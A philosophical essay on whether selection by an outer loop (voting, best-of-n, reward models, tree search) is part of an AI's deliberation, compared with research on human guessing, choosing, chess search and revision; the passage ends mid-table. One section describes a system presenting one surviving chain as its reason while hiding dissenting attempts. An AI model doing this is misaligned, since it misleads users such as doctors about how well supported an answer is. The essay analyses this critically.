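Training can put a developer's standards into a network, and those standards may then belong to the AI, in the way that things people learn from their parents and teachers can become their own. Whether an outer loop's selection belongs to the AI therefore depends on what the AI is and on what makes a standard its own. Philosophers have written a good deal about both questions but very little about outer loops, so anyone who takes a side has to apply work on agents in general.

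The case for including the selection in the agent's deliberation has three steps:

1. The agent is the whole system that produces the answer, including its outer loop and checker.
2. Within that system, selection determines which reasoning counts.
3. Whatever determines which of an agent's reasoning counts is part of its deliberation.

The case against also has three:

1. The thinker is the network.
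2. Deliberation applies the thinker's own standards.
3. A count of answers, or a score from outside, is not the network's standard.

According to one argument, selection is part of the system's deliberation; according to the other, it is something done to the network's output. Both could be true. When a company follows its usual procedures and rejects its engineers' plan, the rejection is part of the company's decision-making and also something done to the plan. So the dispute is partly about whether "the AI" means the network or the system. But each argument also includes a claim about deliberation that could be false whether the agent is the network or the system.

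### Is the agent the whole system?

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner argues that a language model alone is a poor candidate for an agent because it has no memories that last from one chat to the next, no stable goals, and nothing to keep a long plan coherent. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but no grudge remains if you delete the insult from its input. Buckner proposes that language models could serve as inner speech, the silent talk people use to plan and control themselves. The model would be one component of a larger agent, alongside others for memory, perception and evaluation. One of his examples is Tree of Thoughts, which he interprets as an agent exploring and evaluating its own plans before it decides.

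The comparison with people is reasonable, since nobody thinks a person is just her ability to produce sentences. But it supports including some kinds of selection more than others. In the Game of 24, the same network produced the ratings when given a second prompt. In another of Buckner's examples, a robot from Google, one module outputs text indicating whether the robot has grasped a block, and the language model uses that text to plan the next step. In a plain vote, by contrast, nothing goes back to the network.

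Safety testing provides another, practical reason to treat the whole system as the agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize tests that ask a bare language model what it would do in a situation. The software around a model changes its inputs, its possible actions and how it reasons and plans, so they doubt that the answers predict what an agent built on the model would do. Their argument can be extended to best-of-n. If a checker tends to select confident wrong answers, tests of single attempts won't reveal the problem, and retraining the network may not fix it.

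In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat questions about representing the world as mainly about the language model, and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot that developers build by sampling from it. Deliberation doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it consists of thoughts but ends in a decision.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that systems built on language models are normal agents. One of their conditions for being an agent is consistency, and a network that gives both 54 and 52 as answers to the same question seems to fail it. A defender of the whole-system view can use this point, because the outer loop gives the system a single answer. But picking an attempt at random would also produce a single answer, so having one doesn't show that anything has deliberated.

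A bigger difficulty is deciding where the system ends. If everything that helps to produce the answer belongs to the agent, so do the power station and the user who wrote the prompt. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) draw the boundary by goals in *How to Count AIs*, counting one agent for each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires. They are concerned with legal liability, which they illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one.

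By this test, a network and a checker that both work towards correct answers might form one agent. A checker that a company added to keep answers short might not be part of that agent, because it could reject the network's best work. The test is harder to apply to a program that counts answers, because the twins clearly have goals and the program has none apart from its designer's. On the philosopher Patrick Butlin's account, as Millière and Buckner describe it, an agent can learn to select actions that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Having desires requires more, including a coherent set of goals that the system acquired through learning. Most agents built on language models don't meet that requirement, because designers specify their goals. A fixed counting rule doesn't learn, so on Butlin's account it could be part of an agent but not an agent itself.

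### Settling a question without deliberating

In best-of-n and tree search, selection determines which reasoning counts. A plain vote does this only partly, because it selects an answer, and any of the chains that led to that answer could accompany it.

Even where the claim is true, the selection may not be deliberation. A juror might be so tired that she forgets the evidence for the defendant's alibi and votes to convict. Her tiredness is a fact about her, and it determines which of her reasoning counts, but it isn't part of her deliberation. To exclude cases like this, someone who counts the selection as deliberation has to add that it must respond to the merits of what it selects. The argument then covers a checker that assesses reasoning, but it is harder to apply to a bare vote.

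The defender can reply that people sometimes settle a question by a rule that ignores the merits. Someone who has wavered between two flats all week may take the one she preferred on most days. Counting the days is then a step in her deliberation, but only because she had a reason to adopt that rule. In self-consistency, researchers adopted the rule long before anyone asked about the coat. If the AI had chosen the rule for good reasons, the vote would more plausibly be its own than a vote under the developer's rule, even if the two counts were identical. GPT-6 came close to choosing its own method in the Strategist system, when it wrote new outer loops.

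A thinker can't adopt every rule of thought by deliberating about it first, because of the regress that Arpaly and Schroeder describe. Some rules must just be part of how the thinker works. So the fact that a network never chose its outer loop doesn't settle whether the loop's selection is part of the network's own deliberation.

### What makes a standard one's own

An accountant who works out a tax bill applies rules that a legislature made and that she may think are stupid, but the reasoning is still hers. So the claim that deliberation applies the thinker's own standards is plausible only if standards can be the thinker's own when she didn't invent them and doesn't even approve of them. In the accountant's case, the rules seem to count as her own because they guide her as she works, when she writes each line as well as when she checks the total.

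This suggests that a standard belongs to a thinker to the extent that it also guides what the thinker produces. No philosopher has proposed this as a test for outer loops, but it separates some cases well. Developers may train a network with the same reward model that later picks among its attempts. The network then tends to write what the reward model scores highly, so the selection applies a standard that already influences the writing. In that case, it is at least misleading to say that the outside score is not the network's standard.

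A vote is harder to classify. With enough attempts, it returns the answer the network is most likely to give, so the result reflects the network's own tendencies. But a tendency to give an answer isn't a standard by which that answer is right. Someone who usually misspells "accommodate" would agree that her spelling was wrong if you showed her a dictionary.

### Five ways to choose among four attempts

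Suppose a network has made four attempts at a problem. The choice among them could come from any of the following.

| Chooser | What it uses | Where its standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The network, with a new prompt | The full attempts | The network's weights and the wording of the prompt |
| A reward model | The full attempts | Separate training on people's preferences |
| A bare vote | The final answers | A rule in the outer loop |
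| A test suite | The results of running the answers | Tests that a programmer wrote |
| The user, who clicks on the best | Whatever she reads | Her own judgement |

The network has the best claim to be applying its own standards, but the experiments already described complicate that claim. When Chen and colleagues changed their network's instruction, it chose differently, so part of the standard was in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues' model was much better at judging solutions in pairs than one at a time. The attempts a network approves of depend on how someone asks, so it may not have one settled standard. But people's judgements also vary with the wording of a question, and we don't conclude that those judgements belong to whoever asked.

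A reward model is separate from the network that produces the attempts, although it may have started as a copy of that network and learned from similar examples. Its standard can change while the network's stays the same. In a simple vote, everything except the counting rule comes from the network, so in that respect a vote is closer to the network than a reward model is, but it is further away in that nothing assesses the attempts. The selection methods therefore don't fall on a single scale from internal to external.

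Whether a test suite is part of the AI's deliberation depends partly on when the network gets the results. A programmer who writes tests, runs them and fixes what fails is using them in her thinking. A coding agent can do the same if the results go back into the network's input. If the outer loop runs hidden tests only after the attempts are complete, the tests are more like an exam marked after the student has handed it in.

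The user may well reason better than the AI did in any of its four attempts. She can read them all, notice that one adds percentages that it shouldn't, and choose another for that reason. That deliberation is hers, not the AI's, so selecting an answer can involve comparing the attempts and responding to their reasoning without being deliberation by the system that produced them. Anyone who counts a chooser as part of the AI just because it helps produce the answer would have to count the user too. The obvious reason to exclude her is that she has her own goals and standards. But then there must be a better reason to include a reward model than its place in the software, such as a standard that it shares with the network.

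### An editor, a forgetful writer and a new checker

If a writer sends an editor five drafts of an opening paragraph and the editor chooses the fourth, most people would say that the writer wrote the paragraph and the editor chose it. So they are more like Valéry's two people than Dennett's single agent, which supports the case against inclusion. If the two have worked together for twenty years, the writer may know what the editor will like and might have chosen the same draft herself, but the editor still made this choice.

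However, the writer can object. If she rereads the fourth draft and agrees with the editor, the choice becomes partly hers. Plain best-of-n doesn't give a network this opportunity, but a developer could add it by showing the network all the attempts and letting it overrule the checker.

Suppose a writer drafts the same paragraph every morning from Monday to Friday and remembers nothing of the earlier drafts. On Saturday a friend reads all five and picks one. The drafts all reflect the writer's tastes, and if the friend knows those tastes well, the one picked is the one she would have chosen. That is a reason to say that she settled on a paragraph with some help. But she never had two drafts to compare, which is a reason to doubt that the choice was hers.

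Suppose instead that on Saturday the writer reads the drafts herself and picks one, without recognising any of them. The choice is now clearly hers. So in the original case it mattered that she had no chance to consider the drafts together, not that she had forgotten writing them.

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, make a similar distinction precise. They ask whether an agent's name, role and rules, such as a rule about privacy, actually constrain what it does. Each of these might be active at some step of a task without there being any step at which all of them are. If $\Diamond$ means "at some step", then

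$$\Diamond(p \wedge q) \Rightarrow \Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q$$

but the reverse doesn't follow. Their subject is identity, but the logic applies to separate attempts as well. Let $p$ mean that the network's input contains the argument for 54, and $q$ that it contains the argument for 52. With independent attempts, each is true at some step, but they are never true together. The outer loop stores both arguments, but it compares only the answers or the scores. When the loop puts all the responses into one prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' method, the network is in the position of the writer who reads her own drafts on Saturday.

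In the third case, a company replaces its checker overnight and leaves the network unchanged. The next day, the network makes exactly the same attempts at the coat problem, but the system returns 52 instead of 54. If the agent is the whole system, it has changed its mind without meeting any new argument, whereas if the agent is the network, it hasn't changed at all. The second description probably sounds more natural to most people. But a person's standards can also change for no reason, for example after a brain injury, and the new standards still belong to that person.

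Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss the opposite replacement, in which a company switches to a different network mid-conversation. As a network processes each token, it stores intermediate results to use at later tokens. A different network can't use those results, so it has to process the whole transcript again and compute its own. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate what could be lost with an experiment on Claude, which had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began its line and guided the line towards that ending. A new network that took over halfway through would not have this plan and might end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that such a conversation probably has two minds, one after the other, though they accept that this is arguable, because brain surgery could conceivably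 do something similar to one person.

Replacing the checker leaves the network's plans and intermediate results unchanged. That fits the view that the checker was never part of the mind but doesn't prove it, since a person's plans could also stay the same when her taste changes. The effect on later writing is more telling, because someone whose taste in prose changes will write differently afterwards. In best-of-n, a new checker changes which attempt is selected but not what the network generates. In tree search it changes both, because the network continues only from the steps the checker scores highly. Replacing the checker is therefore like getting a new editor in best-of-n, and more like a change in the writer's own taste in tree search.

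### One thinker or many?

Whether the forgetful writer is a fair comparison depends on whether the attempts are drafts by one thinker or the views of several. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that one settled view lies behind them. It describes a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot thinks of an object and the user guesses it. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it had not been thinking of one object all along.

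They apply the same idea to the characters a chatbot plays. On their account, the network and the sampling program together form a simulator, which at any point could continue as any of many characters consistent with the conversation. The simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and the characters only appear to have them.

Shanahan and colleagues were describing models without the later training that makes them reliable assistants. They also note that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its object in a hidden monologue, which current reasoning models can do in their chains of thought. The rhyme about the rabbit shows that even without a monologue, a network can choose a word before writing it. But neither kind of commitment carries over from one attempt to another, because each attempt starts from the prompt, before its chain has committed to anything.

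On this picture, the five attempts at the coat problem don't express one opinion about the price. Before the network writes anything, it gives some probability to continuations that lead to 54 and some to continuations that lead to 52. The attempts could still be one thinker's drafts, because people often write drafts to find out what they think.

Later work on what counts as one AI mind gives several ways to count the attempts. David Chalmers, as Beckmann and Butlin summarise him, distinguishes the model in general, the hardware that runs it, the virtual instance (the model as it runs in one conversation) and the thread (a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last). A virtual instance can move between machines. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real even though no single computer holds it.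 Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over Chalmers's other candidates, but they also take seriously the idea that a mind is tied to a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant.

Nobody designed these views for repeated attempts, but each suggests a count.

| What a mind is | How many minds make the five attempts |
|---|---|
| The model in general | One |
| A virtual instance | Five, with a shared beginning |
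| A thread | Five, but only one continues into the next turn |
| A model with a persona | One, if the persona stays the same |

When the user asks a follow-up question, the network continues from a transcript that contains the winning answer but not the others. Oddly, on the thread view, the mind the user is then talking to has only the winner in its past.

The evidence that a single attempt is unified is also evidence that different attempts are separate. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. They reply that the stored intermediate results are a far richer connection. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. But these links exist only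 within an attempt, so two attempts at the coat problem share the processed prompt and have no links between them after it.

Counting by goals gives a less definite answer. All five attempts aim at the right price, and none gains anything from another's failure, so Arbel and colleagues might count them as one agent. But the attempts support incompatible beliefs about the price. Arbel and colleagues describe a similar puzzle, in which an AI makes seventeen copies of itself to work on a slow internet connection, and say that coherent bundles of beliefs and desires are very hard to find in such a swarm.

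If the attempts are the views of many thinkers, the selection could still be a group's decision. But a group deliberates when its members respond to one another, and people who vote without talking haven't done that. As the discursive dilemma shows, they may also have no shared reason for the result. If the attempts all come from one thinker, that thinker is like the forgetful writer. In both cases the alternatives are never considered together, so a plain vote isn't deliberation, however many thinkers there are.

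### What a filter explains

Even if the selection isn't the agent's own, it might help to explain the agent's reasoning. Philosophers of biology have long disputed how much selection can explain. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can, since that depends on how she learned. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains why a population is made up of organisms with a certain trait, but not why an individual organism has the trait rather than lacking it.

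Karen Neander replied that this overlooks cumulative selection, in which earlier rounds change what is likely to arise later. Suppose a trait needs two mutations, A and B, and B occurs in one birth in a million. If A is useful by itself and has spread through the whole population, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the next million newborns has both. If only one of those newborns carried A, the chance would be one in a million. So selection helps explain why the combination arises, as well as why it spreads.

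Sober's side can accept this and still maintain that selection doesn't explain why this particular organism has both mutations. Without the earlier selection, its parents would probably not have existed, so there would have been a different organism rather than the same one without the trait. This reply assumes that an individual could not have had different origins. Whether selection explains the traits of individuals is still disputed. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, finds it surprising that what selection can explain should depend on such a metaphysical idea, and argues that the reasoning uses a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends the view that selection doesn't explain these traits. *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain*, a reply to Bence Nanay, another critic of Sober,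 argues that Nanay doesn't address Sober's claim.

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, but best-of-n closely resembles the classroom example. The checker explains why the user gets attempt 5, but not why attempt 5 multiplies 80 by 0.75, because the network had finished writing before the checker scored anything. This conclusion doesn't depend on any view about the origins of individuals. Neander's reply doesn't apply here, since no attempt builds on an earlier winner. In the earlier ten-step example, where only about one complete attempt in 1,000 is right, each new attempt has the same odds however many the checker has already rejected.

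In tree search, selection is cumulative. Once the checker has kept nine correct steps, the network's next step completes the solution half the time, so the checker helps explain why the chain exists at all. Someone on Sober's side could reply that the network wrote the tenth step, and that the checker explains only why the network was continuing from those nine. That is true, but explaining the whole chain requires both the network and the checker. The outer loop therefore helps shape the reasoning in tree search, while in best-of-n it only chooses which reasoning to deliver.

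Reinforcement learning is cumulative too, because each round of scores changes the weights that produce later attempts. A checker used in training therefore helps explain how the network reasons now, even if a different checker selects the final answer.

### Giving the surviving chain as the agent's reasons

A system that makes many attempts often shows only one chain of thought, or a summary of it, and users naturally take this as the reason for the answer. The chain in attempt 5 explains well why the price is 54 euros, but the system may have answered 54 because three of the five attempts ended in 54, or because a reward model gave attempt 5 a score of 0.93. If the system presents the chain as its reason for choosing 54 over 52, it gives the wrong explanation, even though the arithmetic is right. The experiments on chains of thought also suggest that the written steps may not have produced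 the answer even within that one attempt.

Hiding the failed attempts does little harm when the output is a formal proof, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on them. It matters much more when the reader has to judge how convincing an argument is. Suppose a system recommends surgery and gives persuasive reasoning, but seven of its ten attempts recommended waiting. A doctor who reads only the selected attempt won't know that the others disagreed.

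Selection can also make a bad argument much more likely to reach the reader. Suppose a network can't solve a problem, but 2% of its attempts contain a mistaken argument that would convince an expert. An expert who reads a single attempt has a 2% chance of being misled. If the network makes 200 attempts and the checker picks the most convincing, the chance is about 98%. The argument looks the same in both cases, so the expert can't tell how much to trust it without knowing how many attempts there were and what the checker rewards.

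A defender can point out that people also leave out rejected ideas when they give their reasons. But if you ask a person whether she considered adding the two percentages, she can often remember whether she did and why she dropped the idea. She may be mistaken, but she isn't merely guessing. After plain best-of-n, the network's input contains at most the winning attempt. If you ask whether it considered 52, it may give a plausible account of rejecting that answer, but the account won't be based on attempts 2 and 3.

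The outer loop could give a better answer because it has the records. It could report that two of the five attempts ended in 52, give the rule used to pick the winner, and show the best rejected chain.

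## How people draft, revise and guess again

When a network attempts a problem five times, its input for each attempt contains nothing from the others. People can't start fresh like this on demand, because they remember at least some of what they thought a minute ago. Psychologists have come close by asking someone the same question twice and averaging the answers, which is a human version of voting. People also do something like best-of-n when they choose dinner, tree search when they play chess, and revision when they write.

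### Asking the same person twice

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler published an experiment with eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked 255 participants for a second, different guess at each question immediately after the first round. Another 173 guessed again three weeks later. The second guesses were worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than either. Averaging lowered the squared error of the first guesses by about 8% in the group that guessed again at once and by about 18% in the group that waited. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment under a plan registered in advance in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), and averaging again helped in both groups.

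Averaging helps when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose something happened in 1750. Someone who guesses 1770 and then 1790 is off by 20 and 40 years. The average, 1780, is off by 30, which is no better than picking one at random. If the second guess is 1710 instead, it is still off by 40 years, but the average, 1740, is off by only 10.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get more such pairs by making people argue with themselves. They had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events. About half then simply guessed again. The others could see their first guesses and had to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether it was too high or too low, and make a new guess on that basis.

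| First guess averaged with | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same student's repeated guess | 0.3 | 8% |
| The same student's guess after questioning the first | 4.1 | 14% |
| Another student's guess | 7.1 | 18% |

The benefit of questioning the first guess is less certain than the table suggests. About a quarter of the students who did so became less accurate. Critics pointed out that students who simply guessed again repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with 1% for those who questioned it. When the critics measured accuracy in a way that didn't depend on these repeats, the advantage over simply guessing again disappeared. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the result depends on the measure, but reply that the method was meant to get people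 to change their answers.

Averaging many guesses from one person improves accuracy surprisingly little. In three successive years, visitors to Dutch casinos could win money by guessing how many small objects were in a transparent container. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) used the 1.2 million guesses to compare repeated guesses by one person with guesses by different people. They expect the average of ten guesses from one person to be less accurate than the average of one guess each from two people.

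Their explanation divides the error of a guess into three parts: a bias $\mu$ that everyone shares, a bias peculiar to the person, with variance $\tau^2$, and random noise, with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging endless guesses from one person removes only the noise, so the expected squared error is $\mu^2 + \tau^2$. Averaging one guess from each of $T$ people leaves $\mu^2 + (\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/T$. The two are equal when

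$$T = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

In the casino data, the personal bias had about twice the variance of the noise, so unlimited guesses from one person were worth about as much as one guess each from one and a half people. A network that attempts a question a thousand times is like one person guessing a thousand times.

Averaging the answers of 54 and 52 euros to the coat problem produces a price that none of the attempts gave. Voting selects from the answers given, so a question with a fixed set of answers is a closer match. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, showed 113 people the same 80 pairs of faces three times and asked whether both faces in each pair belonged to the same person. First-round accuracy was 81.8%. Combining each person's three answers raised it to 84.0%, while combining answers from three different people raised it to 88.5%. Participants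 changed their decision on more than a quarter of the pairs. When they did, they were more often right two times out of three than one, which is why combining their own answers helped.

Participants answered on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and the researchers combined the answers by averaging the ratings rather than taking a majority vote. Two hesitant answers of "same" could therefore lose to one confident "different", as can happen in the machine methods that take confidence into account.

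In all these studies, the participants supplied the answers and the researchers combined them. According to van Dolder and van den Assem, earlier research shows that people don't average their own guesses as often as they should, and Herzog and Hertwig don't claim that anyone uses their technique spontaneously. So the closest human parallel to a plain vote is a calculation that psychologists do with people's answers, and few would call that calculation part of the participant's thinking. If a participant averaged her own guesses because she knew that averaging helps, the averaging would be part of her thinking.

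Averaging works best when the second guess depends little on the first, so forgetting can help, whereas someone deliberating needs to remember the first idea in order to improve on it. Among the casino visitors, averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when people entered both at once, and by about 30% when more than five weeks separated them. The evidence on waiting is mixed, though. Carragher and Hancock found no clear benefit when their participants did the task once a week, and a registered replication of Vul and Pashler's study didn't confirm the advantage of the delay. Herzog and Hertwig's students got a different second guess by keeping the first in view and looking for what was wrong with it. This is a form of carry-over, which a plain vote doesn't use to produce varied answers.

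### Deciding on very few samples

Self-consistency often uses dozens of attempts, but people seem to manage with far fewer. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which people estimated a cake's total baking time, given that it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible estimate, but individual answers varied widely, with roughly the same distribution as real baking times. If everyone had used all they knew about baking times, their answers should have been much closer together. Each person may instead have thought of one or two plausible times and based their answer on those.

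Vul and colleagues asked whether deciding this way is foolish, and answered with a calculation. An agent has to choose between two options. One of them is right with probability $p$, which is at least 50%, but the agent doesn't know $p$ or which option it is. It imagines $k$ possible situations, each of which favours the better option with probability $p$, and takes the option that most of them favour. If $q$ is the chance that the majority favours the better option, the agent is right with probability

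$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

If every value of $p$ from 50% to 100% is equally likely, an agent that uses no samples is right 50% of the time, and one with unlimited samples is right 75% of the time. The first sample provides two-thirds of that improvement. The table shows the results when acting on a decision takes ten seconds, each sample takes one second, and the only loss from a wrong decision is the time it took.

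| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Decisions in 1,000 seconds | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 67% | 91 | 61 |
| 3 | 70% | 77 | 54 |
| 5 | 71% | 67 | 48 |

The agent does best with a single sample, because extra thought uses up time for other decisions. It would do better with more if sampling were much faster or mistakes were serious. A company running a language model on hard mathematics, where one right answer may justify hundreds of attempts, is usually in this position.

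The calculation assumes that people can decide by sampling and works out how many samples would be sensible. It doesn't show that they do decide this way. If they do, some human judgements are votes too, because the agent's rule is the same as self-consistency. The comparison makes machine voting look more human, but the resemblance is to a quick judgement, since someone who says "about an hour" after a moment's thought about the cake has hardly deliberated.

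### What comes to mind and what gets chosen

Best-of-n uses one standard to produce attempts and another to choose among them. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, found something similar within individual people. In their first study, 185 participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including any they had rejected immediately, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the situation.

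People mostly thought of food they liked, then chose what they could eat. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were above the middle of the scale for general liking, but only 49% were above the middle for suitability. Of the dishes people finally chose, 85% were above the middle for suitability, and general liking made no clear difference to the choice.

Later experiments replaced food with months of the year, to which the researchers could assign any value. Participants made 132 choices between pairs of months and learned how many points each month was worth. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers stressed that the points had nothing to do with the new task. Months worth more points were still slightly more likely to come to mind, but points had no detectable effect on which of those months people chose.

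This division of labour saves time. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions. The agent could instantly recall how good each action usually was, but needed time to work out how good an action would be in the present situation. When past value was a useful but imperfect guide, the agent did best by using it to pick between 2 and 12 candidates and evaluating only those.

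A standard clearly belongs to a thinker if it guides both what she produces and what she chooses, but the experiments suggest that it can be hers even when it does little to guide what she produces. In the dinner study, suitability had only a modest influence on which dishes came to mind, yet it was obviously the participants' own standard when they chose. In Dennett's model, too, Jones can reject considerations that her own mind has produced. So a mismatch between what a network tends to write and what its checker rewards doesn't by itself show that the checker's standard belongs to someone else.

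Unlike in a network, the order of ideas matters in people. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, showed handball players video scenes of an attack and asked what the player with the ball should do. The first option that came to mind tended to be better than later ones, so a player who kept thinking risked replacing a good idea with a worse one. They proposed a rule, also called Take The First, of generating a few options and choosing the first. In *When to blink and when to think*, a later study of 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. The experts in that study were also more intuitive than the rest, so experience may explain part of the difference.

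The rule probably has limits. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested it on chess players. They expected experts making short-term decisions under time pressure to do better with fewer options, and somewhat weaker players making long-term decisions without time pressure to do better with more.

The first of five independent attempts by a network is no more likely to be right than the fifth, because the program draws them all from the same probabilities. A person who stops at her first idea is often treating the fact that it came first as a sign that it is good, whereas a system that stops after one attempt only saves computation.

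### Looking ahead and coming back

The best-known study of how people search is by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. From the late 1930s he gave chess players, including some of the strongest in the world, an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. They often examined a move, left it for another, and then returned to it and looked further ahead, rather than working through the possibilities one by one. De Groot called this progressive deepening.

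Monte Carlo tree search also returns to promising lines and extends them. But a chess player may return to a move because of something she learned in another line. Suppose she looks at a knight move and finds that it fails because her king has no escape square. She then considers a pawn move that would create one, sees that it is too slow by itself, and returns to the knight move to check whether she could play the pawn move first. Her reason for rejecting the knight move gave her the idea for the pawn move, whereas plain tree search would have recorded the failure only as a lower score.

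De Groot found that the masters didn't look much further ahead than weaker but still strong players. They mainly considered better moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) fitted a computer model of tree search to people's moves in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. According to the model, stronger players did plan further ahead. The two studies used different games and different evidence. De Groot relied on what players said, which may leave out a great deal, while the later study relied on a model that may be wrong about how players chose their moves. Still, the model's success shows that a tree search can predict a good deal of human play.

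People also save effort much as the software does. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* reports that people plan a limited number of steps and use habit to estimate the value of what lies beyond. A chess program's value network similarly estimates the value of the positions where its search stops.

Some human pruning is less sensible. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had people plan sequences of moves that each won or lost points. People tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss. Suppose one sequence loses 100 points and then wins 200, while another loses 20 and then wins 20. The first is better by 100 points, but someone who stops at the large loss won't discover this. Participants pruned this way even when it greatly lowered their scores. Huys and colleagues call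 the habit reflexive, and it was stronger in people with mild symptoms of low mood.

### One notice revised twice

Writing differs from these tasks because the writer often doesn't know exactly what she wants until she has written something. Suppose a librarian has to tell the public that her library will close on Mondays. The left-hand column shows her first draft and two revisions. The right-hand column shows three drafts she might have written, each without access to the others.

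| | One draft, revised twice | Three separate drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From March the library will close on Mondays. This will save €20,000 a year towards a new roof. | From March the library will close on Mondays. This will save €20,000 a year towards a new roof. |
| 2 | From March the library will close on Mondays. You can still return books through the slot by the door, and books due on a Monday will be due on Tuesday. | We are sorry to announce that we can no longer open on Mondays. The roof needs urgent repairs, and we have to reduce our costs. |
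| 3 | From March the library will close on Mondays. If you use our computers that day, the community centre has six, free of charge. Books due on a Monday will be due on Tuesday. | From March we will open from Tuesday to Saturday. Closing on Mondays will help us to pay for a new roof. |

When the librarian rereads her first draft, she sees that it answers the council's question about money, not the readers' question about their books. She rewrites it for borrowers, then realises that few people who come in on Mondays borrow anything. Most come to use the computers to apply for jobs. She writes the third version mainly for them, but keeps the sentence about due dates from the second.

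The librarian began by trying to explain the closure and ended by trying to help the people it would affect. A checker that scored the separate drafts for a clear and polite explanation would probably choose the third. It might give the revised notice a low score, because that notice doesn't explain the closure at all. If she wrote a thousand separate drafts, one would probably mention the computers, but the checker would still be scoring for a clear and polite explanation, so mentioning them wouldn't raise that draft's score.

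Linda Flower and John Hayes made this change of goals central to *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981). They asked people to think aloud while writing, and found that writers move constantly between planning, drafting and revising, which many teachers had until then described as successive stages. They also found that the text so far influences what writers do next. Writers create goals as they work and sometimes replace their main goal because of what they have learned by writing.

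Skilled writers can change their goals as they revise, but much human rewriting is closer to replacing one word with a more probable one. For *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (1980), Nancy Sommers had 20 students and 20 experienced writers each write three essays and rewrite every essay twice. The students mostly changed words and phrases, while the experienced writers looked for the shape of their argument and changed it with their readers in mind. *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987), by Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, draws a similar distinction between writers who mainly put down what they already know about the topic and writers who go back and forth between what they want to say and how to say it. For the second group, the difficulty of writing a passage can change what they believe.

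*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts a dispute between Michael Polanyi and Herbert Simon over the same difference. Polanyi thought that even to see a problem, you need some sense of what would solve it, which you can't put into words. Simon replied that a problem is well posed once you have a generator that produces candidates and a test that recognises a solution. Best-of-n and the coat problem both fit Simon's description exactly. The librarian has no such test at the start, and by the time she could write one, after finishing the third version, she would hardly need it.

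Prompting small language models to revise their answers to mathematics problems usually worked less well than voting. But each problem had one right answer, so the models had no goal to refine, and the result may not apply to the librarian's task.

Deliberation also doesn't require a changing standard. Aristotle's doctor deliberates about how to heal without reconsidering whether to. The librarian may not have changed her ultimate end either, if she had always wanted to serve the library's users and only learned what that required. An AI system that changed its goal partway through might stop doing what the user had asked.

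### The methods side by side

The table compares the plain versions of the machine methods with three things people do. The row for OpenDeepThink, which rewrites solutions after comparing them in pairs, shows how closely an outer loop can resemble revision.

| Method | Memory of rejected versions | Criticism in words | Combines parts | Standard can change | Who or what decides to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
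| Writer revising a text | Yes, though incomplete | Often | Yes | Yes | The writer, or a deadline |
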